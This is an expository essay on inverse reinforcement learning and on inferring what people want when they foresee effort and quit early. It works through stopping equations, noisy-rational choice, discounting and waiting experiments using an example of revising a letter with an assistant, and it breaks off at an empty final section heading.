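# Inferring what a person wants when they look ahead and may quit early

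## The problem and the usual way of inferring preferences

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists from choices in the laboratory, and AI developers from demonstrations, ratings and corrections. Most methods assume that people pursue their preferences fairly well and make only random mistakes. That assumption is doubtful for a person who looks ahead, decides that further effort isn't worthwhile, and quits.

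Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to draft a letter, finds the draft too formal, and asks for a warmer tone. The assistant writes a second version, and the person closes the window. The person may have stopped because the second version is good enough (satisfaction), or because it is still too stiff but they don't care much about the tone of this letter (indifference). Or they may care a good deal, but expect that getting the tone right would take another four rounds and decide that it isn't worth the effort (discouragement).

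An assistant that learns from the exchange should draw a different lesson in each case: keep writing the same way, stop fussing over tone, or produce a warm draft sooner. If its designers count every silent exit as approval, training will favour the drafts that wore people out.

For example, suppose each round of correction takes the person 2 units of effort, and stopping now counts as 0.

| Reading of the stop | Worth of fixing the tone | Further rounds expected | Net value of going on |
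|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0 | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Indifference | 1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Discouragement | 6 | 4 | 6 − 8 = −2 |

All three people do best to stop, and the satisfied person and the discouraged one arrive at the same number. (The sum for discouragement is a shortcut. It charges for all four rounds at once, although a real person could break off halfway.)

A log of the exchange shows what the person did, in what order, and when they stopped. It doesn't show their preferences, how burdensome they found the effort, how many rounds they expected, or how far ahead they looked. A mistake about any of the last three can lead to a mistake about preferences. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew this will conclude the walker wanted a stroll.

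Simulations can hide the problem because the designer sets the missing quantities, such as the user's patience, which nobody can measure exactly in a real person. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, the simulated user has a budget of patience. Each clarifying question uses up some of it, and a rejected proposal uses up twice as much as a question. The software tracks the remaining patience exactly, and the experimenters choose whether the assistant sees the figure.

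### Inverse reinforcement learning

The standard technical framework is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a preference function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it, and searches for behaviour that scores well. (Machine learning papers usually call it a reward function, and economists call it a utility function.) IRL does the reverse, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

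The description of the world has a few standard parts. A state is the situation at a given moment, which here means the current text of the letter and the exchange so far. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as asking for a change or stopping. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after each action, including how likely the assistant is to get the tone right when asked.

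Most versions add a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a gain of 6 three steps from now counts as 6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4.4. A low γ describes someone who cares little about later outcomes. People may also discount in less regular ways, and choosing which pattern to model is a separate problem.

The inference itself is Bayes' rule applied to behaviour:

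P(preferences | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preferences) × P(preferences)

The last factor is what the observer believed beforehand. The factor before it is the human model, the assumed rule that links what a person wants to what they do. The observer can read the behaviour from the log but has to get the human model from somewhere else, and every conclusion depends on that model.

Even a correct human model does not uniquely determine a person's preferences. A preference function that gives every outcome the same number is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) take it as settled that IRL cannot recover the exact reward function, and they drop the assumption that the person already acts almost optimally. Their example is a viewer who is still finding out which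 films they like. An observer who knows only that such a learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time can learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much better it is.

### The noisy-rational model

People do not always take the best action, so a usable human model needs room for error. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, as the most popular model of random error in reward inference. It makes better actions exponentially more likely:

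P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of action)

The probability of each action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The parameter β sets how strongly the person favors better actions. At β = 0 the person picks uniformly at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best action.

In the letter example, suppose β = 0.5 and the observer assumes that one more round will fix the tone. For someone who values the fix at 6, correcting is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and stopping is worth 0. The exponentials are exp(0.5 × 4) ≈ 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, so this person corrects with probability 7.39/8.39, about 88%, and stops 12% of the time. Someone who values the fix at 1 stops 62% of the time. If the observer initially thinks the two types are equally likely, seeing the person stop once lowers the probability that they value the fix at 6 from 50% to 0.12/(0.12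 + 0.62), or about 16%.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for the formula. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available on average, the noisy-rational distribution is the one that assumes nothing further about the errors (the maximum-entropy distribution). A larger average shortfall means a smaller β.

Assuming some noise in the person's choices also helps the observer. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) simulated a robot that learned from demonstrations on a grid, and varied how rational the robot assumed the demonstrator was. The robot performed best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. If it assumes the behaviour is random, it learns nothing from the demonstrations. If it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it cannot distinguish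 between the many preference functions that share the same best path.

### One formula for several kinds of behaviour

The formula is now used well beyond demonstrations. To apply Jeon and colleagues' method to any piece of human behaviour, the observer specifies which options the person was choosing among and what outcome each option stands for, then puts the outcomes into the formula and applies Bayes' rule.

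For a demonstration, the options are all the courses of action the person could have shown, and each represents itself. A comparison is simpler because the person sees only two results, A and B, and picks A with probability exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)].

Corrections need interpretation. When someone pushes a robot arm at one point of its path, Jeon and colleagues take the push to stand for a whole new path, smoothly bent to pass through the corrected point. Similarly, if someone edits a letter to make the greeting warmer, the edit could be treated as a request to make the rest warmer too. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reports a user study in which participants spent less effort and less time interacting with a robot that learned its objective from such pushes than with a controller that did not learn.

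A person who can switch a machine off chooses between "off", which halts the machine where it is, and doing nothing, which lets it carry on as planned. Reaching for the switch is therefore evidence that the plan was worse than halting. Dragan writes out the same comparison for a "stop" command in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*.

The recipe gives an awkward answer for the person who closes the window on a draft. It treats leaving the letter alone as choosing the letter as it is, so closing the window counts in the draft's favour. Yet it treats switching off a robot as evidence against whatever the robot was doing. Both people stopped, and the difference comes from the options they are assumed to have had. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to guess the options may guess wrong.

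A comparison between two letters also leaves out the work of getting from one to the other. The formula can include that work if the analyst scores actions by everything expected to follow from them, rather than scoring finished outcomes. Dragan's slides and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) both score actions this way. The paper studies AI agents playing games over several rounds, where an action's value can change with the assumptions about planning or about the other player while the preferences stay fixed. An analyst modelling early quitting has to put most of the effort into that value, which depends on how much work the person expects the remaining rounds to take and what they expect to gain from them.

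### Why random noise does not describe early quitting

People quit for many reasons, and β can absorb the errors left by a crude value only if those errors have no consistent direction and so cancel over many interactions. Someone who overestimates the effort ahead errs towards stopping every time, so their errors don't cancel with others from correcting too much.

The discouraged person in the table values the fix at 6 but expects it to take four rounds. Going on is therefore worth −2 to this person, who stops about 73% of the time when β = 0.5. Over ten letters, that comes to roughly seven stops and three corrections. An observer who starts at even odds and still assumes that one round would be enough puts the chance that this person cares about tone at 16% after one letter and around 1 in 8,000 after ten. The additional letters make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

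Estimating β from the data, as Dragan recommends, does not fix the inference here. Under the one-round assumption, a person who cares gains 4 by correcting, and no value of β makes such a person stop more than half the time. An indifferent person with β = 1 stops 73% of the time, exactly as often as the discouraged person does. The fitted model would therefore predict the stops perfectly but infer the wrong preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) makes the general point that simulated people with systematic biases do not match the noisy-rational model at any positive β.

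*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what the person values.

Steinhardt and Evans worked through a case closer to quitting. Alice, a simulated person, has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last one because she gives too much weight to the present. After six days of waiting, an IRL model that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the work it takes. When she finally does it, the estimate jumps back to about where it started, because the model can explain the whole sequence only by assuming heavy noise. A second model, which allows for her kind of discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.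 Alice is procrastinating rather than discouraged, but the inference fails in the same way, because the first model treats each further day of waiting as more evidence of indifference.

A related flaw is that the noisy-rational model treats each error as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. Even if the observer already knows that the commuter wants the quickest way to work, the model predicts route B on day five, because it treats past deviations as irrelevant to future ones. Their model instead applies the noise to a person's whole way of acting, and it predicted real players in a cooperative cooking game far better than the standard model did. This result fits the idea that people roughly pursue their goals, but not the assumption that their errors are unrelated.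 Errors from quitting early are also related, because a person whose last two corrections had no effect is more likely to give up on the third.

Current methods still make this simplification. Standard methods for training language models on human preferences fix β and so treat departures from the preference function as uniform noise, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always yields an incorrect reward function. The size of the error varies by case, and a rough model of human behaviour may do little harm where people rarely quit early. I would not expect more data alone to help where they quit early often.

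### The assistance game and the order of work

In the methods described so far, the system only watches the person act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a model, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act together. Both are scored by the person's preference function, which only the person knows at the start. The person may then have reason to act partly to teach the machine, which violates the usual IRL assumption that people behave as though nobody were learning from them.

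To interpret an early exit, an analyst first models the decision to continue, because a stop can't be interpreted without an account of what the person was weighing. That account needs a model of the person's patience and foresight. The analyst then considers people who act to steer the system, since steering changes what their actions are evidence of. Only then can the analyst ask what even unlimited data would reveal, and which questions to ask or observations to collect before the person leaves. The remaining steps are to fit the model, test it on behaviour not used in fitting, and use the inferred preferences to train an AI system.

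## How a person who looks ahead decides to continue or quit

After every draft, a person revising a letter can accept what they have or put more effort into another round. This is an optimal stopping problem. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) studies a version in which a decision maker receives noisy information piece by piece, incurs a cost for each piece, and incurs a final cost on stopping that depends on what they choose. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) applies the idea to salespeople. Each further moment on a call gives some indication of whether the customer will buy, but it also uses time that could go to another prospect. Another round of revision likewise takes time that the letter writer could spend on something else.

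### The stopping equation

Call the value of the person's situation after t rounds W(t). Then

W(t) = max{ M(t), E[W(t+1)] − c }

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that may follow it. M(t) is what the person gets by stopping, and c is the effort of one more round. E[W(t+1)] is the value they expect after that round, averaged over how the next draft might turn out. Since W(t+1) includes the same choice between stopping and going on, the equation already accounts for quitting later. The person goes on when the continuation value, E[W(t+1)] − c, exceeds M(t).

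We can solve the equation by starting at the end. If the person will quit after the tenth draft whatever happens, W(10) equals M(10). That gives the value of going on after the ninth draft, which gives the value after the eighth, and so on back to the start. The equation doesn't include effort already spent, so someone who has done five rounds should choose as a newcomer would if both have the same draft and the same expectations.

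*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) works out the equation for someone looking down a page of search results. This user keeps track of the best result so far and a running estimate of how good the page is. When they stop, they take the best result or fall back on something available elsewhere. In the letter example, the best result would be the best draft so far, the estimate would be the person's opinion of the assistant's skill, and the fallback would be writing the letter themselves. By looking at one more result, the user may find a better one and also learns whether the rest of the page is worth looking at.

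In Ma's model, the user's best policy is to stop once the best result so far exceeds the expected value of the next one by a certain margin. This margin shrinks as the user moves down the page, because they have less left to learn. A person who expects little from an assistant will therefore accept a draft that someone with higher expectations would send back.

Simulated users often have patience set as a separate quantity. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the experimenters randomly choose how many questions an impatient user will answer, and *Beyond Oracle Communication* deducts each exchange from a budget. In the stopping equation, how long a person stays instead follows from what they want, how much time or effort a round takes and what they expect.

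### How a wrong guess about effort reverses the order of preferences

Suppose a finished letter is worth G more to the person than stopping now. They expect to need n more rounds and mean to see them through. Going on is then worth G − cn and stopping is worth 0, so the noisy-rational formula becomes

P(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G − cn)))

As before, c = 2 and β = 0.5. Person A badly wants the letter but expects six rounds of corrections. Person B wants it half as much and expects two rounds. An observer who sees many such decisions by each can estimate how often each continues, but doesn't know n and assumes it is 2 for both.

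| | True G | Rounds expected | G − cn | P(continue) | G inferred with n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 | 6 | −2 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Person B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 5 |

The observer infers exactly how much B wants the letter but concludes that B wants it more than twice as much as A does, when A actually wants it more.

The observer infers from a continuation rate of 0.27 that going on is worth −2 to A. If two rounds subtract 4 from the letter's value, the letter must be worth 2. Each round that A expects but the observer leaves out lowers the inferred G by c, so four missing rounds lower it by 8.

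Asking how difficult A and B find the task wouldn't correct the mistake. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a one-step version of the stopping rule, in which a person keeps working while the expected improvement from a little more work outweighs the time and effort it takes. Two people may find a problem equally hard, but one may keep going because they expect more work to help, while the other quits quickly because they don't.

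People seem to allow for false beliefs and strong temptations when they infer someone's preferences from behaviour, at least in simple cases. Evans and colleagues asked impartial people to make such inferences, and their answers resembled those of an algorithm that makes the same allowances. The participants did not attribute odd choices to unexplained error.

### When expectations change during the exchange

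The number of rounds a person expects can also change while they work. Suppose G = 10 and the person initially expects four rounds. Continuing is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and they continue with probability 0.73. In the first round, the assistant misunderstands the request, and the person now expects six more rounds. Continuing is now worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the probability drops to 0.27. A person who always takes the better option would switch from continuing to quitting.

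The person quits because the failure changed their opinion of the assistant. They want the letter as much as before, and each round is no more of a burden. If the failure had only used up one of the four expected rounds, three would remain, and continuing would have become more attractive, at 10 − 6 = 4.

Ma's search user can leave for the same reason. A very poor first result suggests that the whole page is poor, so the user quits even though the cost of looking hasn't changed. An excellent first result also ends the search, because nothing further down is likely to beat it by enough to justify another look. A mediocre one keeps the user going. In one illustration, Ma sets the fallback at −0.5, the expected value of the first result at 0.3 and the cost of a look at 0.15. With these values, a user who applies a one-step rule after the first result continues if that result is worth between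 about −2.8 and 1.8. Before the user looks, there is about a 14% chance that the first result will be good enough to end the search, and about a 1% chance that it will be bad enough to end it. Quitting because of a poor first result is therefore rare at these settings, though a worse opinion of the page or a better fallback would make it more common.

According to Ma, standard models of clicking can't produce this pattern because they assume that a better result always makes stopping more likely. In the letter example, leaving after a dreadful first draft would be taken as a sign that the person liked the draft.

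A bad result changes a person's opinion less when they already know more. In Ma's model, the user shifts their opinion of the page by a fraction v/(v + σ²) of the gap between each result and what they expected, where v is their remaining uncertainty about the page and σ² is the ordinary variation between results. If v and σ² start out equal, the fraction is one half for the first result, a third for the second and a quarter for the third. A bad first draft from an assistant should therefore discourage a new user far more than it would discourage someone with months of experience.

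In an earlier simulation, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, searchers also lost more patience after results that looked less relevant. But this loss followed a fixed rule and did not depend on what they expected to find further down.

### The option to quit later

The formula G − cn subtracts c for every expected round, but a person can often try one round before deciding whether to continue. Suppose again that G = 10 and c = 2, and that the letter is equally likely to take 2 rounds or 10. The average is 6 rounds, so cn is 12, which is more than the letter is worth. By this formula, the person should quit at once.

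Now suppose the first round reveals which kind of letter it is. If it is the easy kind, one more round finishes the job, and the person gains 10 − 2 = 8 from that point. If it is the hard kind, nine more rounds would cost 18 for a gain of 10, so they quit and get 0. The continuation value at the start is

−2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

and the person should try. The first round pays for itself as long as the chance of an easy letter is above one in four. At that point the average cost of finishing is 16.

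Trying is better than stopping even if the first round reveals nothing. The person then finds out after the second round, when the letter is either finished or not, so trying is worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1, which is less than before.

Like person A, this person would gain 10 and expects six rounds on average. But this person is uncertain about the number of rounds and continues 73% of the time, whereas A was certain of six and continued 27% of the time. An observer who knows the average and assumes the person counts all six rounds against continuing will estimate G at 14, an error in the opposite direction from the one about A. To predict the choice correctly, the observer would also need to know how spread out the person's expectations are and how soon the person will learn more.

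A person can make a single correction and then quit without having lost interest halfway. The person in the example does this half the time, even though their G stays the same throughout.

### When foresight makes no difference

In some tasks, a myopic person behaves the same way as one who looks ahead. Suppose the current result is worth v, the desired result is worth V, and each round costs c and succeeds with the same probability p regardless of what happened before.

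A myopic person considers only one round. They continue when its expected gain, p(V − v), exceeds its cost, c.

A person who looks ahead considers trying until they succeed, which on average takes 1/p rounds and costs c/p. They continue when V − v − c/p > 0. Multiplying by p gives p(V − v) > c again.

The two agree because a failure leaves the person's situation unchanged. Trying again is exactly as worthwhile as trying the first time, and continuing never leads to a better position that could justify a try that wasn't worthwhile. The option to quit later adds no value because the person never gains a new reason to quit. The simple formula G − cn is therefore exact here, with G = V − v and n = 1/p.

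Suppose the person discouraged by the failed round converts each estimate of the remaining rounds into a constant chance of success per round, p. If they expect four more rounds, p = 1/4, and the expected reward from the next round is 10/4 = 2.5. This exceeds the round's cost of 2, so they continue. If they expect six, p = 1/6, and the expected reward falls to about 1.7, so they quit. Someone who considered only the next round would have continued and quit at the same points.

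In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) proves that if one model handles every attempt, a user of an AI service should abandon a task after a failure exactly when the chance of success times the value of success is less than the penalty for the delay. The proof assumes that attempts are independent and that the user chooses one fixed probability of abandoning. Mahmood notes that in practice the user's feedback may raise the chance of success from one round to the next.

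Foresight also matters little in Ma's search problem, where beliefs do change. A forward-looking user needs at least as large a margin to stop as a user who looks only one result ahead, so they search at least as long. But in Ma's numerical comparison, the two stopping rules gave nearly identical margins and search lengths. This is probably because any result on the page can be the one the user wants, so each look has a fair chance of being useful on its own.

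### Tasks that pay only after several rounds

Foresight matters when a round that isn't worthwhile on its own leads to a better position. Mahmood models one such case, in which the service begins with a standard model and, after a failure, may pass the task to a slower, more capable one if the user stays.

Suppose success is worth 10 in the letter's units. The standard model succeeds 10% of the time at a cost of 2 per round, so each round loses 1 on average. The capable model succeeds half the time at a cost of 3 per round, so each round gains 2 on average. Staying with the capable model until it succeeds gains 4 on average. Under Mahmood's formula, a forward-looking user should stay after a failure if the chance of moving to the capable model is at least 20%. A user who counts only the next round should stay only if that chance is at least one in three. If the chance is 25%, the first user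 stays and the second leaves, even though they want the same thing and believe the same facts.

Conversely, Mahmood finds that people give up on a standard model that was worth using if they have a high enough chance of being moved to a second model that is too slow to be worth waiting for.

The difference is greater for a task that has no benefit until it is finished. Imagine a job application that is useless until the assistant has corrected the facts, the tone and the format, one per round. Each round has a value of −2 to the person, and the finished application has a value of 10. A person who considers only the next round expects −2 and quits immediately. A person who looks ahead expects 10 − 6 = 4 and continues. If someone else did the first two rounds, both would do the third.

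Many people are somewhere in between, and a discount factor γ can represent this. Suppose the person feels the effort of each round immediately, and the finished application arrives one round after the last effort. Quitting is worth 0, and the value of continuing is as follows.

| Rounds left | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.87 | −2.25 |
| 2 | 4.30 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 3.00 |

The person with γ = 0.5 will finish an application that has one round left but won't start a new one. An observer who ignores discounting would conclude that they barely want the job.

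The formula behind the table comes from Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, simplified here so that every round makes progress. Their main example is physical therapy, where the exercises are unpleasant now and the shoulder recovers much later. They model the person as moving along a chain of states towards a goal. Each effort has a burden and some chance of moving the person one step forward, while skipping it risks losing progress or dropping out. The best policy for such a person is to skip the effort up to a threshold on the chain and always make it beyond that point. An AI system has to infer the burden, the discount factor and the other hidden quantities from what the person does, then decide when to step in by making the effort feel lighter or making the future count for more.

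This model comes close to combining hidden preferences, behaviour that fails the person's own goals, and a decision to quit that depends on the effort ahead. Nofshin and colleagues tested it only on simulated people. Their system had to reduce each person's situation to a single measure of progress, and they also tested it with slightly wrong measures. With the goal in the wrong place, the system scored −21.2, worse than the −15.6 of the best alternative method. With the dropout point in the wrong place, it scored −10.1 and still beat the alternative. With larger errors, it did worse than the alternative in both cases. In the letter example, the distance to the goal is the number of rounds left, which the observer got wrong about person A.

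*Learning with Abandonment* (2018) left for further work the case of a user who learns about a platform while deciding whether to stay. Nofshin and colleagues assume that people already know their chances of making progress, so a failed attempt never changes how much effort they expect to need. Their system is designed to choose interventions, so it needs the person's preferences only as far as they affect that choice. Ma lets expectations change and infers the hidden relevance of results from where people stop, but assumes a fully rational user. Neither of these later models covers someone who both revises their expectations and plans badly.

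## Choosing a model of patience and foresight

The stopping equation describes a person who considers every way the exchange could go and knows the odds of each. An analyst with a log of abandoned letters usually has to use a simpler rule. People leave for different reasons under different simple rules, so the choice of rule affects which preferences the analyst infers from an exit.

The table compares five rules on the case from the last section. The finished letter is worth G = 10, each round takes effort c = 2, and the person expects four more rounds. The assistant then misunderstands the request, and the person's estimate rises to six. S is the effort spent so far, n is the current estimate of the rounds left, and d is the delay before an outcome arrives.

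| Rule | The person goes on | After the misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget B | while S < B | No change, except that S has grown by 2 |
| Random exit | with probability 1 − q each round | No change |
| Planning depth h | while some plan for the next h rounds is worth more than 0 | Quits if the finish is now more than h rounds away |
| Hyperbolic discounting | while the plan is worth more than 0, with each outcome divided by 1 + kd | More inclined to quit, but may also quit without bad news |
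| Recomputed patience | while G − cn > 0 | Quits, because 10 − 12 = −2 |

### How the rules work

With a fixed budget of 8, the person leaves after four rounds, even if a fifth would certainly finish the letter. This rule suits people whose limit comes from outside the task, such as a meeting in ten minutes.

Random exit uses a single number, q, the chance that the person quits in each round. If q = 0.25, the chance that someone is still there after t rounds is 0.75 to the power t, or about 32% after four rounds. The noisy-rational formula reduces to this rule whenever G and n stay the same from one round to the next. Random exit suits interruptions that have nothing to do with the letter and is a sensible starting point when there is little data.

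A person with planning depth h adds up the costs and gains of the next h rounds and relies on a rough guess for everything later:

value = (sum of γᵏ × net gain in round k, for k = 0 to h − 1) + γʰ × guess

If the guess is 0 and γ = 1, anyone who plans fewer than three rounds ahead in the three-round job application from the last section sees only negative rewards and quits. If there is a fourth round, someone who plans three rounds ahead also quits, even though finishing would still be worth 2. This rule is most plausible for long or hurried tasks, where it is hard to work out the whole sequence.

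Hyperbolic discounting divides an outcome's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply the value falls. The value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so a person's ranking of two outcomes can change as they get closer. In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone prefers $80 on day 8 to $70 on day 7, but takes the $70 when day 7 arrives. With k = 1, the $80 is worth 8.89 and the $70 is worth 8.75 on day 0, but on day 7 they are worth 40 and 70. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

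People with this kind of discounting may or may not foresee their own change of mind. Suppose the assistant will produce a passable letter worth 6 after one round and a good one worth 10 after two, ignoring effort. With k = 1, the passable letter is worth 6/2 = 3 at the start and the good one 10/3 ≈ 3.33. When the passable letter arrives, it is worth 6 and the good one 10/2 = 5. A naive person, who doesn't foresee this change, plans to wait for the good letter but then settles for the passable one.

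A sophisticated person predicts that they will settle for the passable letter, so they value using the assistant at 3. A human editor might return only the good letter after the same two rounds, for a fee that lowers the letter's worth to 9.5. The sophisticated person would then hire the editor, because the discounted value is 9.5/3 ≈ 3.17, which is more than 3. An observer who ignored the discounting would think that the naive person was content with a passable letter and that the sophisticated person had a low opinion of the assistant.

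Recomputed patience is the stopping rule from the last section with a running estimate of the rounds left. It fits best when the person keeps getting evidence during the exchange about how much work remains.

### What the waiting experiments rule out

McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, tested whether people adjust their patience to the delays they experience. Forty people in a New Jersey shopping mall each spent ten minutes at a laptop. A yellow light stayed on for an unpredictable time and then paid 15 cents. Participants could wait for the 15 cents or take 1 cent at any moment and start again.

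For half the participants, delays were spread evenly between 0 and 12 seconds. The best policy is then never to quit, because waiting becomes more attractive as time passes. The average wait is 6 seconds at the start, but someone who has already waited 8 seconds has only 2 more to go on average.

The other half faced a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are very long. A quarter of the delays ended within 0.8 seconds, half within 3.6 and three quarters within 15.9, and the longest possible delay was 90 seconds. For someone who has already waited 3.6 seconds, the median remaining wait is 12.3 seconds. The best policy here is to give up after about 2 seconds.

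McGuire and Kable measured average willingness to wait over the first 11 seconds. The median was 9.73 seconds in the group with evenly spread delays and 3.34 seconds in the other group. The difference began to appear within about a minute. It remained when they counted only trials in which the person waited at least one second; the medians were then 10.74 and 7.38 seconds.

The experimenters assigned people to the groups at random, so a personal patience budget or exit rate cannot explain the gap. A budget that people set separately for each situation still can, because the best policy in the heavy-tailed group is itself a fixed time limit. To distinguish such a budget from recomputed patience, an analyst needs cases where new information arrives partway through, such as a failed round of corrections. *Medial Prefrontal Cortical Activity Reflects Dynamic Re-Evaluation During Voluntary Persistence*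 reports brain imaging signals that developed differently during identical delays in two such environments. This hints at recomputed patience, but a countdown to a different time limit might also produce different signals.

The results also suggest that a change of mind isn't always a failure of self-control. People in the heavy-tailed group began to wait and then gave up, which looks like hyperbolic discounting but was the profitable choice. McGuire and Kable argue more generally in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) that someone who doesn't know how long a reward will take can be right to abandon it. A letter writer whose assistant usually succeeds within two rounds, and otherwise needs ten, is in much the same position after the third failure.

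People did not adjust perfectly, however. The best policy would have earned about $11.25 in either group. The median participant earned $10.69 with evenly spread delays but only $7.29 with heavy-tailed ones, where some people hardly waited and others waited far too long. A model that assumes people quit at the best time would therefore produce wrong estimates of what many of them wanted.

Later experiments support the main finding. In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, stressed participants waited 6.45 seconds longer in an environment that rewarded persistence than in one that did not. *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence* notes that people differ considerably in how long they usually wait and how readily they adjust. A model for many users therefore needs to set both for each user.

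Expectations can also depend on whether a promise seems reliable. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children could eat one marshmallow or wait up to 15 minutes for a second. They waited 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition. In two conditions with failed commitments, they waited 535 seconds when the failures had negative outcomes and 394 when the outcomes were positive. The drop after positive outcomes is hard to explain by disappointment, but it fits the idea that the children had become less sure the second marshmallow would come.

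The marshmallows were the same in every condition, so an observer who used waiting time to measure how much the children wanted a second one would have reached the wrong conclusion. In the letter example, a person who thinks the assistant has only a 50% chance of ever getting the tone right should count the finished letter as 5 rather than 10 when deciding whether to do the work.

People may also quit because their time has become more valuable. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* found that participants quit sooner when the average reward rate was higher. A busy professional may therefore abandon a letter after two rounds while a student with a free afternoon continues, even if both want the letter equally and expect the same amount of work.

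### Effort already spent

The stopping equation does not include past effort, and a budget makes people more likely to leave as they use more of it. Sunk-cost persistence is the opposite tendency, in which people stay because they have already invested so much.

*Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* reports that mice became more likely to keep waiting for a reward the longer they had already waited, beyond the effect of having less time left. This appeared only after the researchers extended the range of waits from 1–15 seconds to 1–30 seconds. Time spent in the zone where the mice considered an offer had no such effect.

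An analyst can test for all three patterns by adding one term to the noisy-rational formula:

P(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G − cn + κS)))

If κ = 0, past effort makes no difference, as in the stopping equation. A positive κ represents sunk-cost persistence, and a negative κ represents patience that runs down. With κ = −1, each unit of effort spent leaves one less to spend.

Suppose G = 10, n = 6, c = 2 and β = 0.5, and the person has already done four rounds, so S = 8. They continue 27% of the time if κ = 0 and 73% of the time if κ = 0.5. An observer who left out the sunk-cost term would infer G = 14 from the higher figure. Ignoring sunk costs can therefore make a preference look stronger than it is. Results from mice waiting for food do not establish the value of κ for a person revising a letter, but they are a reason to check before fixing it at zero.

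### Patience budgets in conversations with assistants

Li, Park and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-driven Approach to Estimate User Satisfaction in Multi-turn Dialogues*, included an effort budget in a method that learns from conversations with digital assistants. They assumed that people allow more effort for harder tasks. In their simulations, the budget was the number of details in the request plus the number of services it involved, such as hotels and trains.

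Their method estimates the cost of each turn and the budget for each task together, using the following conditions:

- If the task succeeds, budget − total cost ≥ 0.
- If the task fails, budget − total cost < 0.
- One turn before the end, some budget must remain in either case.

Li and colleagues recognised that people might leave before the budget runs out if they expect the rest of the task to go badly. In a second version, the person quits when the predicted remaining cost exceeds the remaining budget. The prediction is

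remaining cost = (cost so far / budget for the finished parts) × budget for the remaining parts × s

where s is a number up to 1 that scales the prediction down. Without this scaling, most of the simulated conversations ended within a few turns.

Suppose a job application has four parts, and a person budgets 3 units of effort for each, or 12 in total. The first part takes three rounds and uses 6 units, twice as many as planned. With s = 0.5, the person predicts that the remaining parts will take (6/3) × 9 × 0.5 = 9 units. Only 6 units are left, so they quit. With the simple budget, they would stay for three more rounds.

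If the application is worth 12 to this person, they should continue under the stopping equation, since 12 − 9 = 3. Li and colleagues' rule also subtracts the 6 units of effort they have already put in, which corresponds to κ = −1. The rule lets patience depend on expected effort, but it also assumes that past effort counts against continuing, and the mouse results contradict that assumption. An analyst could keep the prediction of remaining effort and estimate κ separately.

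In the simulations, the version with foresight was 87.2% accurate at predicting whether forward-looking users would quit, compared with 83.0% for the simple budget. The original assistant completed 7.6% of these users' tasks. Retraining it on the preferences inferred with the simple budget raised this to 26.7%, and retraining it on those inferred with foresight raised it to 31.8%. These users followed the same quitting rule as the model, so we would expect this gain if the method works and the rule is true.

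Li and colleagues also applied the method to 1,500 conversations between crowd workers and dialogue systems, this time measuring the budget left without predicting future cost. Workers with more budget left at the end gave higher ratings for appropriateness (correlation 0.92). But some successful conversations ended with no budget left, which the model does not allow. They suggest this may be because the workers were paid to take part and did not follow the budget rule. Data from paid testers may therefore be a poor guide to the patience of ordinary users.

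### Temptation and false beliefs

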